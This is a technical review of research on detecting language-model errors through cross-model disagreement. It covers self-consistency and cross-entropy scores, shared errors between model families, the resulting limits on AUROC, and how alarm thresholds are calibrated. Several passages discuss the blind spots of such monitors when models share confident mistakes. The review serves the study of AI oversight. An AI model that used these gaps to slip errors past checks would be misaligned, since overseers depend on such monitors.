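*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compared whole answers by meaning. It used five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer, on the first 100 questions of each of ten tasks. A separate program converted each answer into a vector representing its meaning, and the similarity between two answers was the cosine of the angle between their vectors.

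From these similarities they calculated three scores for each model and question:

- **Self-disagreement** is 1 minus the average similarity among the model's own answers.
- **Total uncertainty** is 1 minus the average similarity between the model's answers and those of the set of models.
- **The cross-model term** is total uncertainty minus self-disagreement.

The three scores correspond roughly to entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence, but they require only the text of the answers, not probabilities. Unlike KL divergence, the cross-model term can be negative, which happens when a model's answers resemble other models' answers more than they resemble one another.

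Each method used ten answers per question, either all from one model or two from each of the five. Llama-3-70B judged whether the answers were right. The table gives the AUROC for five of the tasks, averaged over the five models.

| Task | Self-disagreement | Cross-model term | Total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining facts from several documents) | 0.582 | 0.654 | 0.733 |
| CoQA (conversation about a passage) | 0.659 | 0.774 | 0.800 |
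| TriviaQA | 0.774 | 0.600 | 0.817 |
| GSM8K | 0.617 | 0.529 | 0.651 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.533 | 0.541 | 0.557 |

Adding the other models helped in all five tasks, and on TriviaQA it helped more than drawing extra answers from the same model. In a separate TriviaQA test, five answers from five models gave AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.93, compared with 0.71 to 0.84 for twenty answers from one model. Repeated sampling does little to expose an error that a model makes nearly every time.

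The researchers also found that, among the 5% of answers with the lowest self-disagreement, wrong answers had clearly higher cross-model terms than right ones. *Verify when Uncertain* (Xue, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme that uses a second model only when the first model's self-consistency is in a middle range, to save computation. This scheme would accept the most consistent answers without a check, although they include confident errors that a second model could help catch.

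GSM8K is again difficult. The cross-model term alone was barely better than chance, far below the 0.898 that Gorbett and Jana obtained by comparing final answers. This is probably because Hamidieh and colleagues compared the full text of the solutions, and two correct solutions can look dissimilar if they use different wording or methods. When a task has a short final answer that software can extract, comparing only that answer seems much more effective.

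The average also doesn't show that the method failed for one model. Llama-3.1-8B was the most accurate of the five models on GSM8K, at 69%, and its cross-model term had an AUROC of 0.346, meaning that the other models tended to differ from it more when it was right. Including the other models lowered Llama's AUROC from 0.727 to 0.626 and raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 0.524 to 0.656. With only 100 questions, each of these figures is uncertain by about 0.05 or more, but the drop for Llama is large enough to take seriously.

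### Does diversity matter more than capability?

Gorbett and Jana argue that on MMLU, using a reference model from a different family matters more than using a more capable one. Across the 13 pairs with accuracy gaps above five points, the rank correlation between the gap and CMP's AUROC was only 0.12. The highest AUROC, 0.896, came from using Qwen-7B as the reference for OLMo-7B, which is similar in size. If correct, this would help with supervising advanced models, because a different model of the same size could check a model when no stronger one was available.

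The size of the gap is a poor measure of the reference model's ability, though, because the gap can also be large when the answering model is bad. CMP's performance tracks the reference model's own accuracy more clearly. Its AUROC was at least 0.69 on all 11 MMLU pairs whose reference model scored above 60%, and between 0.56 and 0.59 on the four pairs with a less accurate reference model. The same pattern appears with a single answering model. For Gemma-270M, CMP reached 0.828 with Qwen-7B as the reference model, 0.710 with Llama-8B, and about 0.57 with either Llama-1B or Qwen-0.5B. OLMo-7B and Qwen-7B are similar in size, but their MMLU accuracies are 56% and 72%.

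Gorbett and Jana also paired Qwen-0.5B and Llama-1B with a larger model from the same family and with one from another family, which allows a direct test of the effect of family. The table gives the AUROC of CMP, with the reference model's accuracy on the task in brackets.

| Task | Answering model | Reference model from same family | Reference model from other family |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Qwen-0.5B | 0.841 (72%) | 0.749 (62%) |
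| MMLU | Llama-1B | 0.817 (62%) | 0.786 (72%) |
| TriviaQA with passage | Qwen-0.5B | 0.816 (65%) | 0.616 (43%) |
| TriviaQA without passage | Qwen-0.5B | 0.793 (59%) | 0.776 (67%) |
| TriviaQA without passage | Llama-1B | 0.938 (67%) | 0.738 (59%) |
| GSM8K | Qwen-0.5B | 0.664 (90%) | 0.644 (61%) |
| GSM8K | Llama-1B | 0.653 (61%) | 0.652 (90%) |

The reference model from the same family did better in all seven comparisons, though by only 0.001 in one of them. In three of the seven, it was the less accurate of the two reference models. Models from one family may express answers in similar ways, which would produce fewer false alarms caused by differences in wording. Two answering models are too few to show that a reference model from the same family is generally better, but these results don't support the claim that differences between families drive the signal.

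The models still need to differ somewhat. When Hamidieh and colleagues replaced the other four models with copies of the answering model with random noise added to their parameters, the improvement was generally smaller. They also found that the cross-model term worked best on tasks where the models tended to get the same questions right (a correlation of 0.72 across tasks). The most useful set of models for this method would agree on right answers but give different wrong answers.

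The reference model's capability mattered in different ways on the other two tasks. On TriviaQA with the passage, CMP did better when the accuracy gap between the two models was larger, with a rank correlation of 0.63. Gorbett and Jana's explanation is that the reference model must know facts the answering model lacks. On GSM8K there was no clear trend. Qwen-7B solves 90% of the problems and Llama-8B 61%, but when they only read Mistral-7B's solutions, CMP reached 0.662 with Qwen-7B and 0.704 with Llama-8B. The order reversed when the reference models solved the problems themselves and their final answers were compared with Mistral-7B's, with 0.963 for Qwen-7B and 0.815 for Llama-8B.

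### Where the scores fail

CMP's worst result was on TriviaQA with the passage, with Qwen-7B as the reference model for Mistral-7B's answers. CMP's AUROC was 0.421, below chance, while Mistral-7B's entropy reached 0.847. Gorbett and Jana note that the two models are almost equally accurate, at 65% and 64%, and suggest that a reference model with similar gaps in its knowledge will not assign low probability to the errors.

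Shared ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral-7B's perplexity on its own answers did even worse, at 0.301, and that score doesn't involve a second model. The contrast with entropy is strange. The surprisal of a greedily chosen token can't exceed the entropy at the same position, so the two scores should usually rise and fall together. The software may have scored slightly different tokens from those the model generated, for example after converting the answer to text and back.

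Wording is another source of error. If the reference model assigns most of its probability to "the Netherlands" and the answer is "Holland", CMP will be high although the answer is acceptable. Gorbett and Jana say that CME is less sensitive to wording. It did much better than CMP for some model pairs on TriviaQA. For example, when Qwen-7B scored OLMo-7B's answers with the passage included, CME reached 0.843 and CMP 0.466.

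Both scores also did poorly with a very weak answering model. Gemma-270M solved 5% of the GSM8K problems, and CMP's AUROC averaged 0.515 over its four reference models. Gorbett and Jana suggest that answering models need roughly 10% accuracy, because otherwise nearly all the solutions given to the reference model are wrong and there is no contrast between right and wrong ones. But having few right answers makes an AUROC noisier without necessarily lowering it, and comparing Gemma-270M's final answers with Qwen-7B's gave an AUROC of 0.956. A more likely problem is that Gemma's few right solutions read much like its wrong ones.

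Gorbett and Jana never used a reference model less accurate than the answering model, but anyone checking the strongest available model would have to use one. Li and colleagues got good results from smaller reference models, but only within one family and with a different measure of disagreement.

### Earlier tests with stand-in models

In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) had already used a second model's token probabilities to score another model's answer, in almost exactly the way Gorbett and Jana do. They wanted to detect false statements by models whose developers do not release token probabilities, so they had an open model read the text and calculated two averages. One was the open model's average surprisal, which is the logarithm of CMP, and the other was based on its entropy and is very close to CME. Gorbett and Jana cite the paper only for its main method, which compares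 many samples from one model, and write that, to their knowledge, nobody had previously applied a second model's token probabilities to another model's answer. Their contribution is the much wider range of model pairs and tasks, not the scores.

The earlier test used 238 short biographies and similar passages written by GPT-3. People labelled each of their 1,908 sentences as accurate, partly inaccurate or entirely made up. The table shows each score's correlation with the inaccuracy of whole passages. A useful score should have a high positive correlation.

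| Model reading the passages | Average surprisal | Entropy score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 itself | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| LLaMA-7B | −0.03 | 0.19 |
| OPT-30B | −0.32 | 0.00 |

The open models did much worse than GPT-3's own probabilities, and OPT-30B assigned lower probabilities to the more accurate passages. Manakul and colleagues attribute the poor results to style, since a model that would have written the passage differently can assign low probabilities to common words. Accurate biographies may also contain more specific names and dates, which a model with less knowledge can't predict. A weak reference model from another family can therefore give misleading scores when used to judge factual text.

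The correlation also depended on how the researchers combined the token scores. With LLaMA-30B, it was 0.22 for the plain average but −0.23 when they took the highest surprisal in each sentence and averaged over sentences. The best version of the paper's main method, which asked a language model whether each sentence was consistent with twenty further passages from GPT-3, reached 0.78. Generating and comparing more text again worked better than using token probabilities.

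*Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023) used Llama 2 70B's confidence in its own answer to a multiple-choice question as a stand-in for GPT-4's confidence in its answer to the same question. Llama 2 never read GPT-4's answer, and its confidence could be high even if it had chosen a different option. The method is therefore only a partial precedent for CMP, because it measures how hard a question is, whereas CMP also depends on what the answering model wrote.

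Across 12 sets of questions, Llama 2's confidence predicted GPT-4's correctness with a mean AUROC of 0.657, slightly better than the 0.646 for GPT-4's own stated confidence. Combining the two confidence scores raised the mean AUROC to 0.699. Llama 2 was less accurate than GPT-4 (59% compared with 74%), so a weaker model's confidence can help predict whether a stronger model is correct.

Shrivastava and colleagues found that stand-in models worked better when they tended to get the same questions right as the main model. The correlation between the stand-in's correctness and GPT-4's was 0.39 for Llama 2 70B and 0.19 for the 13B version, which was a less useful stand-in. A model that struggles with the same questions as the main model is a good guide to difficulty, but it may be a poor choice for catching the main model's confident mistakes because it is more likely to make them too.

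## When both models make the same mistake

When both models assign high probability to the same wrong token, cross-entropy and KL divergence are as low as if the token were right. No other disagreement formula would help, because any such score depends only on the text and the two models' predictions, which don't show which token is right. Adding up the scores over a wrong solution doesn't reveal the error either if the models agree throughout.

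### The highest possible AUROC

Suppose that a fraction $q$ of the answering model's wrong answers are shared errors, and that their failure scores are distributed like those of right answers. Suppose also that every other wrong answer scores higher than every right one. Now draw one wrong and one right answer at random. With probability $q$ the wrong answer is a shared error, which scores higher than the right answer half the time. With probability $1-q$ it is some other error, which always scores higher. The AUROC is therefore

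$$q\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + (1-q)\cdot 1 = 1-\tfrac{q}{2}.$$

If 40% of the errors are shared, and shared errors have the same distribution of disagreement scores as right answers, the AUROC cannot exceed 0.8. A threshold that flags 5% of right answers would then catch at most 62% of all errors, because it would flag only 5% of the shared ones. If the answering model gets 30 of 100 questions wrong, 12 of those errors are shared. Even a monitor that rejected only the other 18 errors would accept 82 answers, about 15% of them wrong.

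Real detectors usually do worse, because they also miss errors that only the answering model makes. If $a$ is the AUROC on those errors and $b$ is the AUROC on shared errors, the overall figure is

$$(1-q)\,a + q\,b.$$

With $q = 0.4$, $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.5$, the AUROC is 0.68. If both models are more confident in a popular misconception than in a typical right answer, $b$ is below 0.5 and the AUROC is lower. If they tend to be less confident when they share an error, $b$ is above 0.5 and the AUROC can exceed $1-q/2$.

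### Estimating the share of shared errors

For final answers, $q$ is the probability that the reference model is also wrong when the answering model is wrong, multiplied by the probability that their answers match when both are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) makes a similar split, into "joint failure" and "error agreement". Many published figures cover only one of these probabilities.

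The reference model cannot share more errors than it makes, so $q$ is at most its error rate divided by the answering model's. If the answering model is wrong on 50% of questions and the reference model on 10%, $q$ is at most 0.2 and the ceiling on the AUROC is at least 0.9. If the models are equally accurate, error rates alone put no limit on $q$.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. On HELM, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

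These percentages are larger than $q$ because they leave out every question that either model got right. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) cites more useful figures from the same work, in which pairs of models gave the same wrong answer on 9.2% of all HELM questions and 17.7% of all Hugging Face questions. For an answering model that is wrong on 30% of the HELM questions, the 9.2% figure would make $q$ about 0.31 and the ceiling about 0.85.

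Some pairs of models make the same mistake far more often than the average pair. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same wrong option on more than 99% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Comparing the two models' answers would reveal almost none of their errors on those questions.

Gorbett and colleagues also ran their own experiment, on 15 open-weight models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. Each model judged whether fixed claims were true, and the researchers read its verdict from its activations with a linear probe. They counted how often both models in a pair accepted the same false claim. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the two error rates on false claims and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors, this happens at a rate of

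$$e_1e_2 + \rho\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}.$$

The first term is the overlap expected if the errors were independent. With error rates of 10% and 5%, it is 0.5%, while the greatest possible overlap is 5%.

On average, the less accurate probe disagreed with only 39% to 43% of the more accurate probe's errors, depending on the type of probe. The two probes shared the other 57% to 61%, which would put the AUROC ceiling at about 0.7. But that ceiling applies when the more accurate model is the one answering. If the models have error rates of 5% and 10% and are both wrong on 3% of claims, they share 60% of the more accurate model's errors but only 30% of the other's. A true-or-false claim also has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree.

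### Smaller studies of agreement on wrong answers

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond. Each question had four options, and a model's answer was the one it gave most often over repeated samples. The expected rates in the table come from shuffling the wrong answers, which preserves each model's preference for particular option letters.

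| Model compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 67% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 71% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 50% | 27% |

The difference for Opus is not statistically significant. GPT-4.1 was wrong on about half of the GPQA questions in the wider study. If it was also wrong on about half of these 46, it made about 24 errors, and 6 to 10 shared answers would give a $q$ of roughly 0.25 to 0.4.

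*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure from testing 15 models on 305 four-option questions. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper does not explain how it calculated this average. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, a question missed by only one model counts as 100%, and two models picking wrong options at random would average 67%. The figure may therefore not be comparable with the 60% on HELM. Some of the hardest questions also required a document that the models did not have or a court ruling issued after their training, so models could fail together without sharing a misconception.

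*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, but the definition of an error accounts for much of this. Spiro subtracts the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from the forecast probability, so every model's error contains the same outcome. Two forecasters who picked probabilities at random between 0 and 1 would have an error correlation of 0.75 if half the questions resolved to yes. All three models also overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a common bias.

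In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models label 1,000 pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neither. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs. They gave a unanimous answer on 319 pairs and were right on 90.9% of those, so on 29 of the 51 they all chose the same wrong label. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of these errors are debatable.

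### Questions without answer options

Two models can easily give the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, because there are only a few to choose from. A mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, so two models that both fail may still disagree.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems, or 5.2%. Chen also gave models the same 79 GPQA questions in two formats. At least one model got each question right in multiple-choice form, but all of them missed the same ten questions when they had to write their own answers. Removing the options therefore makes it more common for all the models to fail on a question, even though it lets them give a wider range of wrong answers. Lucky guesses in the multiple-choice format probably explain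 part of the difference.

Chen did not count how often two models gave the same wrong answer. The average correlation between two models' errors on MATH-500 was 0.53. With that correlation, an answering model that is wrong on 30% of problems and a reference model that is wrong on 16% would both be wrong on about 14%. The reference model would fail on 46% of the answering model's errors, compared with 16% if the errors were independent. If half of those shared failures produced the same wrong answer, $q$ would be 0.23.

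*The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) has the same limitation. It gave five models 500 everyday calculations and measured how closely pairs of models matched in which calculations they got right. The highest correlation was 0.65, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. This measures whether models fail on the same calculations, but not whether they give the same wrong answer.

Models can also make the same omission. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) studied four systems that searched companies' annual reports for financial thresholds in the companies' loan agreements. About 5% of the reports in which all four found no threshold contained one. Because reports without thresholds are common, this meant that all four missed the threshold in about one in eight of the reports that had one. In a sample of 16 such misses, the systems never simply overlooked a clause they had been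 given. The misses may have come from which passages the systems received or how they applied the definition, and a second model with the same inputs could repeat either mistake.

The answer comparisons by Gorbett and Jana give an upper limit on $q$ for worked arithmetic. Their average AUROC on GSM8K, 0.898, is the mean of the share of wrong answers that differed and the share of right answers that matched. The second share cannot exceed 100%, so at least 79.6% of the wrong answers differed and $q$ is at most about 0.2. The same calculation gives a limit of about 0.49 for MMLU.

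### From final answers to token probabilities

These studies compare verdicts or final answers that models reached separately. In cross-entropy disagreement, the reference model reads the answering model's solution, so it may assign high probability to an answer that it would not have given on its own, as in the ice-cube example. Conversely, two models might reach the same wrong answer by different methods, and the reference model could then assign low probabilities to steps in the other model's solution.

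On GSM8K, shared final answers explain little of the scores' weakness. With a $q$ of 0.2, AUROC could still reach 0.9, but CMP averaged only 0.623 on the same pairs. Most of the shortfall must come from other causes, such as the reference model following the text or differences in wording that hide the errors. Choosing a reference model that makes different mistakes would not remove those problems.

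Two models that choose the same wrong answer may not be equally confident in it. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two models that assign probabilities of (0.99, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.49) to two options. Both choose the first option, so comparing their final answers would miss the difference, but the KL divergence from the first distribution to the second is 0.62.

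Models can also be less confident in shared errors than in shared correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues took the claims that both probes in a pair classified as true and ranked them by how close the less confident probe was to a different classification. The ranking separated false claims from true ones with an AUROC of 0.71 or 0.77, depending on the type of probe. Using only the more accurate probe worked slightly better than using both, so the useful signal was a single model's uncertainty, and disagreement added nothing.

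Cross-entropy has an advantage over KL divergence for detecting shared errors because it includes the answering model's entropy. But when the two models' distributions are identical, cross-entropy equals that entropy, so the second model adds no information.

Ding's results are less encouraging. On the questions where GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, GPT-4.1 gave its most common answer in 84% to 93% of samples on average. That is about as consistent as it was over all GPQA questions, where the average was 89%. Repeated answers are only a rough guide to token probabilities, but these errors might not show up as high entropy.

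Asking two models about both a claim and its opposite can expose some of the errors they share. Gorbett and colleagues used pairs such as "61 is below 72" and "61 is above 72." If both models accept both claims, they share an error, which can be detected without knowing the right answer. With a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this method caught 30% to 78% of their shared errors, depending on the dataset. It cannot catch an error when both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

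### Do unrelated families share fewer errors?

One way to try to avoid shared mistakes is to choose a reference model from another developer, trained on different data, so that the two models fail on different questions. Two studies allow a direct comparison.

| Study and measure | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, error correlation on mixed benchmarks | 0.528 | 0.459 |
| Chen, error correlation on MMLU-Pro | 0.402 | 0.380 |
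| Gorbett and colleagues, error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, false claims both accept, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Gorbett and colleagues, false claims both accept, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Errors are less correlated between models from different families, but the correlation remains substantial, and the number of shared errors barely changes. In the experiment by Gorbett and colleagues, correlation accounts for only about half of the overlap in errors, and the rest depends on how often each model is wrong.

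A small loss of accuracy can therefore cancel the benefit of using a reference model from a different family. Suppose the answering model is wrong on 30% of claims. A reference model from the same family with a 15% error rate and a correlation of 0.36 would share about 35% of those errors. A reference model from another family with a 20% error rate and a correlation of 0.26 would share about 36%. This may partly explain why the same-family reference models did better in Gorbett and Jana's tests.

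Other results suggest that family is a weak guide to which models share errors. Kohli's nine judges came from seven families, but their average error correlation was 0.391, which a standard formula for correlated votes treats as equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Differences in question difficulty, measured by human disagreement, explained less than 14% of the resulting loss of accuracy on that dataset. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested models on rough numerical estimates, could not distinguish error correlations within families from those between families.

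Manrique and colleagues found that models' answers clustered by ability rather than by developer. Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's. This result is weaker evidence because they also counted agreement on right answers, and two accurate models must agree on most questions.

How often two models make the same mistake depends much more on the particular pair than on whether the models are related. In the experiment by Gorbett and colleagues, the share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs. Measuring shared errors on a labelled sample of the intended task is a better way to choose a reference model than going by who developed the models.

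### Shared errors as models improve

More accurate models tend to agree more when they are wrong. In the regression by Kim and colleagues, agreement on wrong answers on HELM rose from about 60% to 74% when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Having the same developer added only 2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy added about 5 points, while a shared developer added 7 and a shared architecture added 8.

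Goel and colleagues found the same trend with a measure that uses the probabilities of the answer options. For each question, they calculated the chance that two models would choose the same option if each sampled from its own distribution. They averaged this over all questions to get $c$ and compared it with $c_0$, the value expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

$$\kappa = \frac{c-c_0}{1-c_0}.$$

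One study measured the similarity of models' mistakes on a scale where independent models score 0 and models with more similar mistakes score higher. It sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. On both benchmarks, similarity rose with accuracy.

The trend may arise partly because accurate models answer the easy questions correctly, so their remaining errors may be concentrated on questions with an unusually tempting wrong option. The baseline $c_0$ does not correct for this, because it is calculated as if independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. This suggests that difficulty is not the main cause, but it does not rule out tempting wrong options, because a question can be difficult without having one.

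Mistakes in the answer key also matter more as accuracy rises. If 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, they produce about a tenth of the apparent errors for a model that scores 70%, but half for a model that scores 94%. When two models both give the true answer to a question whose key is wrong, they appear to share an error.

The number of undetected mistakes can fall even when $q$ rises. Suppose an older model is wrong on 40% of questions and shares 30% of its errors with the reference model, while a newer one is wrong on 10% and shares 60%. The reference model would catch a smaller proportion of the newer model's errors, and the ceiling on the AUROC would fall from 0.85 to 0.70. But the number of shared errors, which go undetected, would also fall, from 12 to 6 per hundred questions.

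The most accurate model available is harder to check because any reference model will be wrong at least as often, so the reference's error rate puts no limit on $q$. The reference's own mistakes will also make it disagree with some right answers, which adds false alarms to the missed errors. Kim and colleagues found both effects when they used one model's answers to grade others on HELM. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones.

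## Setting and calibrating the threshold

To use disagreement scores as an alarm, someone has to decide how high a score must be to count as a spike. Shen and colleagues published a method for setting this threshold without an answer key. They use it to decide when the reference model should write the next token in place of the answering model, which they call a takeover.

### The quantile recipe

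1. Qwen3-0.6B-Base solves 500 problems from the GSM8K training set. Qwen3-8B processes the same text, which gives a cross-entropy score for every token.
2. The researchers choose a target rate, 3% or 5%, and set a threshold $\tau$ so that this share of all the tokens scores above it. On GSM8K, the 3% threshold is 0.467.
3. They calculate a factor $\lambda$, which they define as the mean of the scores above $\tau$ divided by the mean of all scores.
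4. When the small model solves a new problem, a token with score $s_t$ counts as a spike only if it passes two tests:

$$s_t > \tau \quad\text{and}\quad s_t > \lambda\,\bar{s}_t,$$

where $\bar{s}_t$ is the mean score of the previous 64 tokens, or of all previous tokens if there are fewer.

The first test prevents alarms at scores that are high only relative to nearby scores. In a stretch of routine algebra where scores average 0.01, a score of 0.1 is ten times the local average but still far below 0.467.

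The second test prevents a burst of alarms in a passage where the models disagree at nearly every token, perhaps because they write in different styles. If $\lambda$ is 3.1 and the last 64 scores average 0.5, the next token needs a score above 1.55 to be flagged. But several real mistakes in quick succession also raise the local average, which makes the later ones harder to flag. Disagreement tends to peak near the start of a solution, so the second test is probably strictest there.

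### The reported values of λ

Shen and colleagues repeated the calibration on each of their six benchmarks. The last column of the table is not in their paper. It shows $\tau/\lambda$, which is the same at all three target rates.

| Calibration set | τ at 1% | τ at 3% | τ at 5% | λ at 1% | λ at 3% | λ at 5% | τ/λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.667 | 0.467 | 0.239 | 24.4 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 0.150 |
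| MATH-500 | 3.649 | 1.095 | 0.372 | 23.4 | 7.0 | 2.4 | 0.156 |
| OlympiadBench | 3.509 | 0.997 | 0.293 | 24.0 | 6.8 | 2.0 | 0.146 |
| AMC 2023 | 3.630 | 1.164 | 0.539 | 19.7 | 6.3 | 2.9 | 0.185 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.181 | 0.772 | 0.187 | 27.8 | 6.8 | 1.6 | 0.114 |
| AIME 2025 | 4.121 | 1.306 | 0.417 | 23.4 | 7.4 | 2.4 | 0.176 |

These values of $\lambda$ cannot follow from the definition. The top 3% of scores includes the top 1%, so its mean must be at least a third of the top 1%'s mean, and by the definition the same bound applies to $\lambda$. On GSM8K, $\lambda$ at 3% should therefore be at least 8.1, but the reported value is 3.1. The values at 3% for the other five benchmarks are also too low.

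The researchers most likely divided $\tau$ by the overall mean score, in which case the last column is that mean. The two tests would then be equivalent to a single threshold that equals $\tau$ when recent disagreement is at or below average and rises in proportion to recent disagreement when it is above average.

That is a reasonable rule, but it is much more lenient than the published definition. Under that definition, $\lambda$ would be at least 6.8 on GSM8K at the 5% rate, compared with the reported 1.6. The experiments probably used the lenient values, because the reference model took over at about 13% of tokens in one setting, or roughly eight in every 64. With a $\lambda$ of 6.8, each new spike would need a score of almost 0.9 times the average of the previous eight, even if all the tokens between them scored zero. Few solutions would meet that condition throughout. Anyone repeating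 the method should check which formula the released code uses.

### Do the thresholds transfer?

Shen and colleagues say that one calibration set is enough because their thresholds transfer robustly across benchmarks. They cite the narrow range of $\tau$ at the 1% rate, from 3.18 to 4.12. However, their main experiments used rates of 3% and 5%, where the highest threshold is almost three times the lowest.

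GSM8K, the calibration set, has the lowest threshold for a 3% alarm rate, so using that threshold on any other benchmark gives an alarm rate above 3%. On AMC 2023, 5% of tokens score above 0.539, so more than 5% must score above the GSM8K threshold of 0.467. On the other four benchmarks, between 3% and 5% do. The alarm rate varies less than the thresholds because few tokens score between about 0.5 and 1.3. This variation may be acceptable to someone who wants only a rough limit on the alarm rate. The paper also says refitting the thresholds preserves the accuracy gains, but the appendix it cites for this lists only the thresholds.

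Thresholds transfer less well between pairs of models. *LightReasoner* (2025) compared a stronger "expert" with a weaker "amateur" and found a KL divergence above 0.4 on 20% of tokens. In the Qwen3 pair, only 3% of GSM8K tokens had a cross-entropy above 0.467, even though cross-entropy is never smaller than the KL divergence in the same direction.

Li and colleagues set a separate Jensen–Shannon divergence threshold for each model family, using the family's smallest model and 100 problems from the MATH training set. The thresholds were 0.50 for Qwen2.5, 0.60 for Qwen3 and 0.85 for Gemma3. These values must use base-2 logarithms, because the divergence cannot exceed 0.69 with natural logarithms. The natural-logarithm equivalents are 0.35, 0.42 and 0.59. With Qwen2.5-1.5B as the reference model, the best threshold stayed near 0.50 for answering models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. A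 threshold may therefore carry over between model sizes within a family, but a new family needs its own threshold.

### Target rates and realised rates

In Shen and colleagues' experiments, the reference model wrote about 4% of the tokens when the target was 3%, and about 13% when the target was 5%. The second test can only remove alarms, so with the 5% target, at least 13% of tokens must have scored above a threshold that only 5% exceeded during calibration.

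The harder benchmarks explain part of the difference. Another cause is that the researchers calibrated on text that the small model wrote alone, whereas each takeover changes the text that follows. If the reference model writes "Wait", the small model may be unsure how to continue, which raises the cross-entropy at the next few tokens.

Repetition loops could have a similar effect. If half of the calibration tokens are in loops and score near zero, a threshold that flags 5% of all tokens flags 10% of the tokens outside loops. Takeovers that help the small model avoid loops would then raise the alarm rate towards 10%, even if nothing else changed.

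The realised rate varied little from problem to problem and was fairly predictable once measured, so the researchers report their results by realised rate. *Divergence-Routed On-Policy Distillation for Language Models* (2026) tries many thresholds for each of several scores, including entropy and both directions of the KL divergence. It compares the scores at the same realised rate, which is fairer than comparing them at the same nominal threshold.

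### How often the alarm is right

A quantile threshold fixes the fraction of calibration tokens that are flagged, but not the fraction of flags that mark real errors. It would flag 3% of the tokens even if every calibration solution were free of errors.

Suppose a model writes 100 solutions of 400 tokens each, and 70 of them are wrong, each because of a single token. A threshold set to flag 3% of tokens flags 1,200 of the 40,000. If it catches 80% of the tokens that caused the errors, 56 of the 1,200 flags are correct, or 4.7%. Now suppose a better model gets only 10 solutions wrong, and the researchers recalibrate the threshold to flag 3% of its tokens. At the same 80% catch rate, only 8 of the 1,200 flags are correct, or 0.7%.

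In general, if a share $e$ of all tokens are fatal errors, the alarm catches a share $c$ of them, and it flags a share $r$ of all tokens, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{e\,c}{r}.$$

A 3% alarm rate over 40,000 tokens produces 1,200 alarms. If only 70 of the tokens are fatal, at most 5.8% of the alarms can fall on fatal tokens, even if the alarm catches every error. Lowering the alarm rate raises this limit in practice only if the fatal tokens have the highest scores, which is far from certain. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) selected the positions where two models differed most, using the KL divergence divided by the sum of their entropies. These included one position where the models preferred different dollar-sign notation for formulas and another that involved a heading mark.

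*Sparse but Critical* proves a limit on how far a combined system can diverge from the reference model when the reference model takes over wherever the KL divergence exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$. The KL divergence between the combined system's whole solutions and the reference model's is at most $\varepsilon$ times the expected number of tokens without a takeover. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 400 such tokens, the limit is 40, which allows the two to write almost entirely different solutions. Even a tight limit would only make the system resemble the reference model, including its mistakes.

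### Abstention curves

To relate a threshold to errors, one needs answers already marked right or wrong. Gorbett and Jana used such answers to draw abstention curves. They sorted the answers by score, kept those with the lowest scores and measured how many were right, then repeated this while keeping different shares of the answers.

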